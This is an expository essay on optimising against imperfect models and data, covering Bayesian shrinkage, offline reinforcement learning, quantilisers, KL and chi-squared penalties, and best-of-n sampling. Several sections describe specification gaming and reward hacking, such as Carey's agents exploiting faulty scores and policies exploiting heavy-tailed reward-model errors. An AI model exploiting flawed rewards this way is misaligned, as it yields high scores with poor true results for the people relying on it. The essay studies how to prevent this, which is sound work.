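Repeating the best recorded trip takes 40 minutes, but a model that learns the travel time for each stretch of road finds a 20-minute route that nobody has driven from start to finish.

Filtered imitation finds only part of the best route. At the bridge, the south road led to the hospital in 10 minutes and the north road in 30, so a policy that copies the better choice goes south. But at the depot, both choices led to a 40-minute trip, so the recorded totals give no reason to prefer either. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability will average 30 minutes. The trip that started on the north road took 40 minutes only because the driver took the slower road at the bridge. A learned model of value corrects for this by adding the time to the bridge to the *best* time from the bridge, which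 gives 20 minutes for north and 40 for south. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn sequences of actions from rewards, call this stitching.

The model can be used to find the best route even if the log gives only total times. Suppose the log includes a third trip, south and then north, that took 60 minutes. If the times of the stretches add up, the missing route must take 40 + 40 − 60 = 20 minutes, which makes it the fastest. This calculation needs the slowest trip in the log, which a method that keeps only the top-scoring trips would have discarded. With ten stages and two roads at each, there are 1,024 routes, but eleven well-chosen totals are enough to predict them all.

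All of this depends on a route's time being the sum of the times for its two roads. That could fail if the first north road reaches the bridge on its upper deck and the second south road leaves from the lower deck. If changing decks takes half an hour, the new route takes 50 minutes. Neither of the two trips in the table includes that change, so the delay can't be predicted from their times.

### The Bayesian argument

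The strongest theoretical case for the model comes from Bayesian statistics. An analyst starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the different functions that *f* might be, and updates it with the data *D* to get a posterior. An action's posterior mean, μ(*a*), is its average value under the posterior. The analyst's beliefs are calibrated if actions with a given posterior mean are worth that amount on average.

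If the beliefs are calibrated, the action with the highest posterior mean is the best choice by definition, because nothing else has a higher expected true value given the same information. The selection error has gone too:

$$a^*=\underset{a\in\mathcal A}{\arg\max}\;\mu(a),\qquad \mu(a)=\mathbb E[f(a)\mid D]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb E[f(a^*)\mid D]=\mu(a^*)$$

The data determine which action *a*\* is, so its expected value is its posterior mean. This holds whether the search covers ten actions or ten billion.

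Shrinking the estimates to posterior means protects the bakery when it picks the top score, because a posterior mean is right on average over breads that got the same marks, and the bakery knows the marks. An ordinary unbiased mark is right on average only over many tastings of bread whose true quality is fixed, and the bakery doesn't know the true quality. This distinction, which Smith and Winkler draw, answers an objection from commenters on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, who argued that shrinking only produces new estimates, the highest of which will disappoint again.

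One commenter gives an example in which shrinkage changes the choice. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has an estimate written on it. The first is correctly marked 50. For each of the other nine, somebody rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference to the true number of coins. These boxes are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of the nine contains 45 coins, so the first box is the best choice.

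A Bayesian can reach the right answer without knowing that. The nine estimates have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5. Only about 7 per cent of the variation can be real, so the Bayesian should pull each estimate 93 per cent of the way to the group's average of 48.6. The box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, and the box marked 50 becomes the best choice. The hierarchical models mentioned earlier use the same idea, learning the amount of shrinkage from the whole set of options. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to A/B tests, the randomised trials in which companies compare versions of a product.

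The boxes are an easy case because we know how the dice work, whereas the bakery has no such knowledge of its model's errors.

### When a lopsided choice is right

An action with the highest posterior mean can look like a textbook failure. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that is rewarded either for each turn it spends on a square to its left or for each turn it spends on a square to its right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to the left square being the rewarded one and 49.9 per cent to the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

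Armstrong argues that this policy is correct. Alternating would waste turns moving between the squares. Someone who cared only about the right square would also choose this policy over alternating if they didn't know in advance which square the robot would find more likely. The choice feels wrong because real objectives differ from the robot's. Armstrong sets out four conditions that must hold before anyone can trust such a policy.

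- The decision-maker must average over all the candidate objectives, weighted by probability, and not just maximise the likeliest one.
- The true objective must be among the candidates, without an unfairly low probability. Learning methods usually favour simple functions, while what people want is complicated, so this often fails. Armstrong thinks it is the hardest condition to meet.
- The candidates must be on a common scale. Otherwise the search puts its effort into whichever candidate is easiest to push to a huge value.
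- If the true objective has diminishing returns, the model must include them. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both.

With diminishing returns, the robot should divide its time between the two sides, even without a special rule for caution. Suppose the value of a square grows with the square root of the turns spent there. If we ignore travel, a hundred turns on the left have an expected value of 5.01, while fifty on each side have 7.07.

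So the Bayesian argument is sound, but a bakery can't rely on it if its candidate objectives leave out shelf life. The argument's conditions matter less when the objectives are easy to satisfy together. If a third square scores fairly well on both candidate objectives, Armstrong's robot goes there, and a mistake about the probabilities does little harm.

### Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient

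Bayesian optimisation, a method for planning expensive experiments one at a time, makes the difference between the two ways of choosing precise. After *n* experiments, a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, assigns a posterior mean μₙ(*a*) and a standard deviation σₙ(*a*) to every action *a*. A formula then scores each possible next experiment. Two popular formulas differ in whether they allow the final answer to be an untried action.

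*Expected improvement* assumes that it may not. Suppose experiments have no noise, and let *y*⁺ be the best result so far. Testing *a* helps only if *a* itself beats *y*⁺:

$$\mathrm{EI}(a)=\mathbb E\big[\max(f(a)-y^+,\,0)\big]=(\mu_n(a)-y^+)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma_n(a)\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_n(a)-y^+}{\sigma_n(a)}$$

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

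The *knowledge gradient* allows any action as the final answer. It measures how much a test of *a* is expected to raise the highest posterior mean anywhere in the action space:

$$\mathrm{KG}(a)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a'\in\mathcal A}\mu_{n+1}(a')\;\Big|\;\text{test }a\text{ next}\Big]-\max_{a'\in\mathcal A}\mu_n(a')$$

The formulas agree when tests are noiseless, each test gives information only about the action tested, and no untried action has a posterior mean above *y*⁺. They differ when one result changes beliefs about other actions.

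Suppose the bakery knows its present recipe is worth exactly 0, and it has one test left. It could add a little salt, which would change the value by an unknown amount θ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It believes removing the same amount of salt would have the opposite effect, −θ. Or it could try a new flour, whose value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 and is unrelated to the salt.

| Next test | Expected improvement | Knowledge gradient |
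|---|---|---|
| More salt | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| New flour | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Using expected improvement, the bakery would test the flour, because the salty loaf is less likely to be a big success. Using the knowledge gradient, it would test the salt, because either result is useful. If the salty loaf is better, the bakery adopts it, and if it is worse, the bakery adopts the less salty recipe without testing it.

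The whole difference between 0.40 and 0.80 comes from trusting the model. If the present amount of salt is ideal, a change in either direction makes the bread worse, and the bakery would adopt a bad recipe because another one did badly.

Noise is another reason to prefer the knowledge gradient. When marks are noisy, *y*⁺ may just be a lucky mark, but the formula above uses it as if it were the true value. Practitioners often work around this by replacing each tested action's mark with its posterior mean, which already brings the model into the choice.

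When no tests are left and labels are noiseless, someone who must return a tried action picks the best observed example, while someone who may return any action picks the learned model's optimum. If the model is calibrated, the second choice has at least as high an expected value, because it maximises the same function over a larger set. Someone who still insists on a tried action must either distrust the model or care about risk as well as expected value.

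### When copying successes makes a policy worse

Imitation can also fail in a way that a model of value avoids. One popular way to learn from past experience is to label each recorded attempt with whatever it happened to achieve and treat it as a demonstration of how to achieve that. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) show in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that a policy trained this way can get worse.

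In a simplified version of one of their experiments, a robot has two buttons. The red button opens door 1 with probability 0.7 and door 2 with probability 0.3. The blue button opens door 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. People ask for each door equally often. At first the robot correctly presses red for door 1 and blue for door 2.

1. In the log, half the presses are red and half are blue. Red presses opened door 2 in 15 per cent of all attempts and blue presses in 20 per cent.
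2. A policy that imitates the presses that opened door 2 therefore presses red 43 per cent of the time and blue 57 per cent. Its success rate for door 2 falls from 40 to 36 per cent.
3. When the robot collects new data with this policy, red presses are more common in the log, so the next copy presses red 65 per cent of the time.
4. After many rounds it always presses red, and the success rate falls to 30 per cent.

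Eysenbach and colleagues trace the problem to a hidden averaging step. The method first mixes the actions taken for every goal, then gives more weight to those that led to the desired outcome. The reweighting always improves on the mixture, but the mixture may be much worse than the behaviour aimed at one goal. In their two-goal example, one round of copying lowers the reward by about 13 per cent. More data or a larger network doesn't help, because the fault is in the method's objective.

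Their correction trains another policy that imitates all the data regardless of outcome, and divides by it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s,g)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{copy}}(a\mid s,g)}{\pi_{\text{all}}(a\mid s)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s,g)$$

Here *s* is the situation and *g* is the goal. For door 2, the ratio is 0.43/0.5 for red and 0.57/0.5 for blue, a proportion of 3 to 4, which is the same as that of the true success rates. The ratio is thus a learned model of how well each action works, although nobody trained one explicitly. The last factor starts from what the robot did when it was actually asked for door 2, so the correction does not change the correct policy. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues also had to discard attempts that the policy for the achieved goal would have been much more or less likely to produce. They left this step out of their main experiments, where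 it proved unnecessary.

In a simple navigation task, one goal was requested nine times as often as the other. Plain copying learned a near-optimal route only to the common goal, while the corrected method learned both. On five standard simulated tasks, the correction produced a median gain of only 3 per cent. The median gain was 149 per cent when the researchers skewed the actions in the data and 62 per cent when they skewed the goals. They suspect the usual benchmarks are accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform.

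This problem arises when someone wants one policy to serve many purposes and trains it on everybody's successes. It doesn't affect a bakery that picks its best loaf, because with a single goal there is nothing to average. Eysenbach and colleagues note that repeated copying reaches the best policy in that case, provided that every update is exact and each round collects new data aimed at that goal.

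### Learning values or learning a policy directly

Another alternative to imitation is to adjust a policy directly, without predicting scores, until it would have earned the highest score on the recorded data. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, compare this with fitting a model of value and choosing the action with the highest predicted value. They study neural networks large enough to fit every training record exactly. Each record contains only the score of the action taken in that situation.

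Suppose a hospital chose between two drugs by tossing a coin. For a certain patient, drug A would score 0.9 and drug B 0.6. Direct policy learning maximises

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

where *xᵢ* is the patient, *aᵢ* the drug given, *yᵢ* its score and *pᵢ* the probability with which the hospital gave it. With a small set of policies this works well, because a good result for one patient has to be traded against results for others. But a network that can treat each patient separately maximises the sum by giving every patient the drug in the record, since every score is positive. If the coin chose B, the policy learns to give B. It has learned the coin tosses.

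A model of value doesn't have this fault. If the patient got B, the model learns that B scores 0.6, and its prediction for A comes from similar patients. If the coin flip had given the patient A instead, the model would have learned that A scores 0.9. Predictions of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B fit either record perfectly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective with this property *action-stable*.

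Subtracting 0.75 from both scores would make direct learning work here, because A would then count as good and B as bad. But the right number to subtract lies between the best drug's score and the other drugs' scores. It can differ from patient to patient, and finding it is about as hard as learning the values.

The value model's policy falls short of the best policy by at most 2/√τ times the model's typical error on the data, where τ is the smallest probability with which the hospital gives any drug to any patient. The factor is about 2.8 if the hospital chooses between two drugs by flipping a fair coin, and 20 if it gives one drug to only one patient in a hundred. For direct learning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that in some noiseless problems, a policy that copies its choice from the most similar recorded patient still loses half the possible gain, however much data it has. They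 conjecture that something similar holds for neural networks.

Their experiments support this. In an artificial problem with two actions and 100 training records, they kept the situations and scores fixed, redrew the random actions 20 times, and retrained each time. The directly learned policies varied widely, while the value-based ones hardly changed. Over 50 fresh datasets, seeing only one action's score per situation had essentially no effect on the value-based method's performance but made the direct method much worse.

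They then used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where the action is choosing a label. Direct learning did badly when a correct label scored 1.1 and a wrong one 0.1. It did far better when they lowered both scores by 0.2, to 0.9 and −0.1, although the shift doesn't change which label is right. The value-based method had the lowest error when the labels in the data were chosen at random. Direct learning with the lowered scores matched it only when a hand-designed policy chose them. These results come from a single dataset with one training run per method.

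Brandfonbrener and colleagues also describe a case in which copying the actions helps. If the hospital's doctors usually chose well and recoveries were very noisy, the doctors' choices might carry more information than the scores. The researchers warn that direct learning may do better when models are small and have the wrong form, when actions are continuous, or when some actions never appear in the data.

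### Calibration away from the data

The Bayesian argument is also weakest when an action is missing from the data. The bakery in the earlier example searched 10,000 recipes like those in its record, where the model's error was 1, and 10,000 unlike any of them, where the error was 3. It took the predictions at face value and chose an unfamiliar recipe worth about 1.2. A Bayesian who knows both error sizes halves the familiar predictions and cuts the unfamiliar ones to a tenth. The top choice is then almost always a familiar recipe worth about 2.7, so searching the unfamiliar recipes no longer does harm. But a Bayesian who believes the error is 1 everywhere halves every prediction, chooses the same unfamiliar recipe, and expects it to be worth about 6 instead of 1.2.

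*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) makes this objection in general terms. Demski had co-written *Embedded Agency*, which recommended Bayesian shrinkage for selection error, but now withdrew the claim that shrinkage fully solves even that problem. The argument for shrinkage assumes that the prior is correct, or at least that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, but the world is more complicated than any list of hypotheses someone can write down. Feedback can correct a forecaster's repeated over-optimism about ordinary cases, but not about the extreme cases that a strong search selects, because those have hardly ever come up. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a research group working on milder forms of optimisation, adds that the best actions usually lie where designers have little data, so the choice depends heavily on the prior.

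A broader prior doesn't necessarily help. Suppose three candidate objectives are equally likely. One recipe scores 10, 10 and −5 on them, and another scores 4 on all three. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4, but it is terrible if the third candidate is true. Demski points out that a true objective with less than half the total probability isn't guaranteed any protection.

Armstrong replied in the comments that this worst case requires a roughly linear objective. If people know that losing some essential feature would be a disaster, they can build that steep loss into the candidate objectives, and optimising the average will avoid it. He accepted that the true objective must be among the candidates, and proposed defining it by a procedure for working out human preferences, so that a large enough set would contain it by construction. Demski doubted that anyone could work with such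 a large set in practice.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong extends the defence of optimising into an argument against cautious rules in general, such as judging each action by its worst score under any candidate. He argues that any good reason to think such a rule works can also improve the bakery's beliefs, and the bakery can then weigh the danger against possible gains. The worst-case rule can't do this, and would sacrifice almost any amount of quality for a tiny chance of improving the worst score. A commenter objected that the argument fails against an opponent. Someone crossing a field where an enemy has laid mines to catch them should plan for the worst layout, because the enemy has chosen it.

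Armstrong himself says that no weighting helps when an important variable is missing altogether. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, analyses this case, where a proxy omits some features of what people value. If all the features compete for the same resources, maximising the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. In one example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. If the search starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6, it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If it starts with 2 of each, the same end point is a slight improvement on the total of 4, so the harm depends on how well balanced things were beforehand. Neth mostly leaves uncertainty out of his model, but a Bayesian faces the same difficulty, because calibrated beliefs about the panel's marks do not close the label gap.

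The bakery can partly test its calibration. It can fit the model to its 80 lowest-scoring recipes and see how well the model predicts the scores of the best 20, which is closer to the task than predicting a random 20. If the predictions are too high, it can increase the shrinkage. The bakery still can't check predictions about recipes far beyond those 20. Armstrong also concedes that people may be so bad at judging their own biases that a crude, cautious rule is safer in practice.

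## The case for optimising a model but staying near the data

A bakery can use its model to search for a better loaf while limiting how far the choice may move from what the data support. This is a middle course between repeating its best loaf so far and baking whichever loaf its model predicts will be best. Several methods take this approach, and each has a setting that tightens or loosens the limit.

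| Method | What it chooses | Tightest setting | Loosest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | The action with the highest score after a penalty for uncertainty | The actions with the most data | The learned-model optimum |
| Quantiliser | A random action from the top fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour | Ordinary behaviour | The top-rated action that people ever take |
| Divergence penalty | The policy with the best average score, minus a charge for differing from ordinary behaviour | Ordinary behaviour | The top-rated action that people ever take |
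| Best-of-*n* sampling | The top-rated of *n* fresh draws from ordinary behaviour | Ordinary behaviour | The top-rated action that people ever take |

Picking the best observed example sits towards the cautious end. It selects strongly for a high score, but only among actions in the record.

### Pessimism

Suppose every outcome is 0 or 1. Action A has averaged 0.6 over 100 trials, and action B scored 1 in its only trial. Someone who picks the action with the higher average chooses B. A pessimist first subtracts a penalty from each average, using a larger penalty for actions with fewer trials, and then picks the action with the higher result.

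One common penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of *n* outcomes is likely to exceed the true rate. If the pessimist accepts a 5 per cent chance of error for each action, the penalty is √(ln(1/0.05)/(2*n*)).

| Action | Average | Trials | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| B | 1.00 | 1 | 1.22 | −0.22 |

The pessimist chooses A. A success rate can't be negative, so the bound for B just means that one trial gives almost no information.

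If every action has exactly one equally noisy label, and no model links one action to another, all the penalties are the same and the pessimist picks the best observed example. With a model, the penalty is usually a multiple of the model's own uncertainty about each action. Pessimism can then choose an untried recipe, provided that it is close enough to tried ones. (Conservative objective models instead build the caution into the training of the surrogate.)

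The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let *b*(*a*) be the penalty on action *a*, and suppose the penalties are large enough that every true value lies within *b*(*a*) of its estimate. If *a*\* is the truly best action and *â* is the pessimist's pick, then

$$f(a^*)-f(\hat a)\;\le\; f(a^*)-\big[\hat f(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\big]\;\le\; f(a^*)-\big[\hat f(a^*)-b(a^*)\big]\;\le\;2\,b(a^*)$$

The middle step holds because *â* has the highest penalised score. So the pessimist loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however little is known about the other actions.

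The penalties have to be large enough for all the actions at once, so a wider search needs bigger ones. In the earlier example, the bakery's top prediction was about 5.5 among 10,000 familiar recipes and 12.2 among 10,000 unfamiliar ones. The model's standard error was 1 for the familiar recipes and 3 for the unfamiliar ones. Subtracting two standard errors, which would be plenty for a single recipe, leaves 3.5 and 6.2, so the bakery still picks an unfamiliar recipe. To be 95 per cent sure that none of the 20,000 predictions is too high by more than its penalty, it must subtract about 4.6 standard errors. That leaves 0.9 and −1.5, so the bakery usually picks a familiar recipe, worth about 2.7.

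This protection can reduce expected value. Someone who initially thought every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely would now expect A to succeed 60 per cent of the time and B 67 per cent, so would choose B.

### Where pessimism has no advantage

A pessimist who avoids B makes a bad mistake if B always succeeds. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, showed that, in the worst case, this kind of mistake is about as costly as the ones pessimism prevents. They studied a fixed record in which people have tried each of *K* actions at least once, and compared rules that pick the action with the highest value of

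$$\hat f(a)+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}}$$

where *nₐ* is the number of trials of action *a*. A negative α gives pessimism, α = 0 gives the greedy rule of taking the highest average, and a positive α gives optimism, which favours actions *because* people have rarely tried them.

Each of these rules, for any α within the usual confidence range, has a worst-case loss of at most a constant times √(ln(*K*/δ)/*n*_min), where *n*_min is the number of trials of the least-tried action and δ is the accepted chance of error. No method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The pessimistic rule misses the least-tried action when it is the best one, and the greedy and optimistic rules choose it when it is bad but did well by chance in its trials.

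Xiao and colleagues also showed that no method does nearly as well on every problem as the best method for that problem, even when the comparison includes only methods with a good worst case. For any method, there are problems on which one of these other methods does better by a factor that grows without limit as data accumulate.

The case for pessimism therefore depends on which problems are common. Pessimism does well if people have often tried at least one good action, while optimism does well only if they have often tried all the worse ones, which is a much stricter condition. If there are ten actions and chance decides which five have plenty of data, pessimism has the better guarantee at least 99.6 per cent of the time. With two actions and plenty of data on one, the figure is only 50 per cent. These figures compare upper limits on the losses, but Xiao and colleagues also simulated actual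 losses and found that the share of problems on which pessimism did better quickly approached 100 per cent as the number of actions grew.

They then proposed a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value from the data, so a loss counts for more when that value is easy to estimate. By this measure pessimism is close to optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. The criterion suits a bakery whose bakers were trying to make good bread, because their record probably contains many trials of something good, but it is much less suitable for a record of random or incompetent attempts.

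### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits how much more common any action can become, and it doesn't need an estimate of the uncertainty in each score. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

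A *q*-quantiliser works as follows:

1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, π_data, such as what bakers normally bake.
2. Rank the actions by their proxy or predicted score.
3. Keep the best ones until they make up a fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour.
4. Choose one of those at random, in proportion to how common each is.

With *q* = 1 this reproduces ordinary behaviour. As *q* approaches zero, it chooses the highest-scoring action that anyone ever takes. Since the retained actions make up a fraction *q* of the original distribution, step 4 multiplies their probabilities by 1/*q* at most. For any harm *h*(*a*) ≥ 0,

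$$\pi_q(a)\le\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}{q}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi_q}[h]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{data}}}[h]$$

This is the *n*-times bound for picking the best of *n* examples, with 1/*q* in place of *n*. A 1 per cent quantiliser has the same cap on harm as the best of 100 draws, but its average score is slightly higher. If scores follow a normal distribution, its average pick scores 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. No policy with the same cap can have a higher average score than the quantiliser.

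Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out what this guarantees. If the score omits some harm, and ordinary behaviour causes at most *k* of that harm on average, then the quantiliser's expected true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. Taylor proved that no other policy with a cap of 1/*q* has a stronger guarantee. *When to use quantilization* gives a practical justification for the limit on *k*: teachers may leave possible failures out of a reward function, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

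The guarantee requires that the omitted part of the objective can only do harm, or at least that its benefit is limited. Imagine that 1 per cent of ordinary recipes have a hidden harm of 100 and another 1 per cent have a hidden benefit of 100. The average is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But if the harmful recipes have the highest scores, a 1 per cent quantiliser chooses one every time. Carey proves that when the omitted part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. When it has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

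He also warns against the common alternative of maximising a weighted sum of imitation and reward. If maximising this sum leads to an action the demonstrators never take, their behaviour places no limit on the harm.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley and reach a finishing line quickly, but its score at each moment was how far to the right it was, so it could score well by staying on the right-hand hill without finishing. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers were neural networks that imitated the top-scoring human attempts, a form of filtered imitation.

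Programs that optimised the faulty score directly got high scores but poor true results on all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. On the hopping task, copying the top 1 per cent of attempts also clearly beat plain imitation, which copies all of them, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, and quantilising failed to help there, probably in part because Carey had only 380 recorded games and a network can only approximate the top slice of them.

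Applying a quantiliser separately to each step of a long task also weakens the bound quickly. A 10 per cent quantiliser can make each action ten times as likely, so over five steps it can make a sequence 100,000 times as likely. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does a version of this for problems with a finite number of situations, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

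### Penalties on divergence, and errors with heavy tails

People who train language models commonly limit them with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They train a policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat f(a)\big]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{data}})$$

where *D* is the divergence and π_data is the behaviour of the model before this training, which they call the base policy. A larger β keeps the result closer to it.

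The divergence is an average, so it constrains the policy less than a quantiliser's cap does. A policy can make a rare action vastly more likely and still have a small divergence, as long as the action remains rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this defeats the penalty. If the proxy score is written as the true value plus an error, the answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution under the base policy. A tail is heavy if the probability of an error above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

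Suppose an error above *t* has probability 1/*t*², which is a heavy tail. A policy that behaves like the base policy, except that it produces such errors with probability 10/*t*, raises the average proxy score by at least about 10.

- With *t* = 1,000, the divergence is about 0.08 nats.
- With *t* = 1,000,000, it is about 0.00015 nats.

As *t* grows, the divergence goes to zero but the gain in average proxy score remains. The same construction works with any number in place of 10, so a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no divergence. If true values don't have a heavy tail, a policy this close to the base policy has almost the same average true value, and the whole gain comes from rare outputs with very large errors.

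With a light tail, the trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of an error above *t* is e^(−*t*), the same gain takes about 10 nats at both values of *t*. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value, loosening the penalty keeps improving the true result. If true value also has a light tail and no upper limit, the expected true value of the best policy rises without limit as β goes to zero.

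The problem remains when the penalty takes a different form. Kwa and colleagues also consider choosing at random among actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as a quantiliser does. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls back to that of ordinary behaviour if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed. This is consistent with the quantiliser's guarantee, because raising the threshold makes *q* smaller and the guarantee weaker.

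The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies with excellent penalised scores exist, but not that training will find them. If training raises both the score and the divergence, the true value may rise too. Capping the reward also prevents the catastrophe, but it can create another fault. Real financial returns have heavy tails, so a capped reward would give a trading program no incentive to account for the size of its largest gains and losses.

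To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts were close to normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were too.

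Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03, whereas the gains in the theorem require little divergence.

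This is reasonable evidence that these two models had light-tailed errors. It doesn't show that other reward models do, and the search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The reassuring theorem also assumes that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption is false in practice, and they report that the obvious ways of relaxing it make the theorem false.

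### Best-of-*n* sampling and a more cautious alternative

Best-of-*n* sampling needs no further training. Huang and colleagues, whose lower bound of ¼√(*C*ε²) applies to every method that relies on an imperfect model, also worked out how close best-of-*n* sampling comes to it. As before, *C* is the coverage coefficient of a good policy and ε is the model's typical error on ordinary actions. If *R* is the highest possible true value, and *n* is at least moderately large compared with *C*, the shortfall from the good policy is at most a constant times

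$$\underbrace{\frac{R\,C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n}}_{\text{too few good candidates}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{errors in the model}}$$

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, so the first term falls. The second term rises because best-of-*n* sampling can make any answer up to *n* times as common. The model's mean squared error on the selected answers can therefore be as high as *n* × ε².

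Suppose the model scores every answer correctly except for one worthless kind, which it rates above everything else. If this kind makes up one answer in 10,000 and good answers are worth 1, the model's typical error is 0.01. If we draw 100 answers and pick the one the model rates highest, the chance of picking a worthless answer is about 1 per cent. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 10,000 draws and to nearly 100 per cent with 100,000.

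The best *n* balances the two terms. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, and taking *R* = 1, *C* = 16 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.26 for 100 draws, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000. The minimum is 0.22, at a little over 200 draws. Huang and colleagues prove that the increase does occur on some problems, and that even the best *n* can leave a shortfall of roughly ε^(2/3). Making the reward model ten times as accurate reduces this shortfall by a factor of only 4.6, while the lower bound shrinks by a factor of 10.

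They designed a method that closes this gap, called inference-time pessimism. It penalises the chi-squared divergence, which is half of the policy's own coverage coefficient minus one. The policy with the best penalised score has a simple form:

$$\pi(a)=\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\times\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat f(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

The cut-off λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ get zero probability, and the method weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. In practice, the method draws a batch of candidates, uses their scores to find λ, and accepts candidates at random with probabilities proportional to their weights.

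Suppose four equally likely candidates score 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the method always picks the top one, as best-of-4 sampling would. With β = 0.2, λ is 0.4, and the method picks the top candidate 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. With β = 1, it can pick any of the four, with probabilities of about 36, 26, 21 and 16 per cent.

Under the chi-squared penalty, an answer can become at most about *R*/β times as likely, however many candidates the method draws. More computation therefore only brings the result closer to the intended policy. The Kullback–Leibler penalty allows much larger increases. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, it can make an answer up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, compared with about 10 times under the chi-squared penalty.

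With enough draws, the shortfall of the chi-squared method is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}+\beta\,C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The middle term grows if β is so large that the policy stays too close to ordinary behaviour, and the last term grows if β is so small that the policy depends too much on the model. At β = ε/√*C* all three terms are equal, and the guarantee matches the lower bound apart from a constant.

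Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school and university questions with definite answers, using small language models of up to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. For each question they generated about 20,000 answers and drew repeated samples from them. The figures below are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single ordinary answer, with standard errors of about 2. They are for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, with 8,192 draws.

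| Reward model | Best-of-*n* sampling | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the smallest reward model, OASST, best-of-*n* sampling made the answers worse than not selecting at all, while the chi-squared method did not. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same reward model gave −20.1 with best-of-*n* sampling and +10.3 with the chi-squared method. With the largest reward model, the chi-squared method's caution was a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues found that, on one sample question, ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. In such a case, someone who draws enough candidates and picks the highest-scoring one will always be correct.

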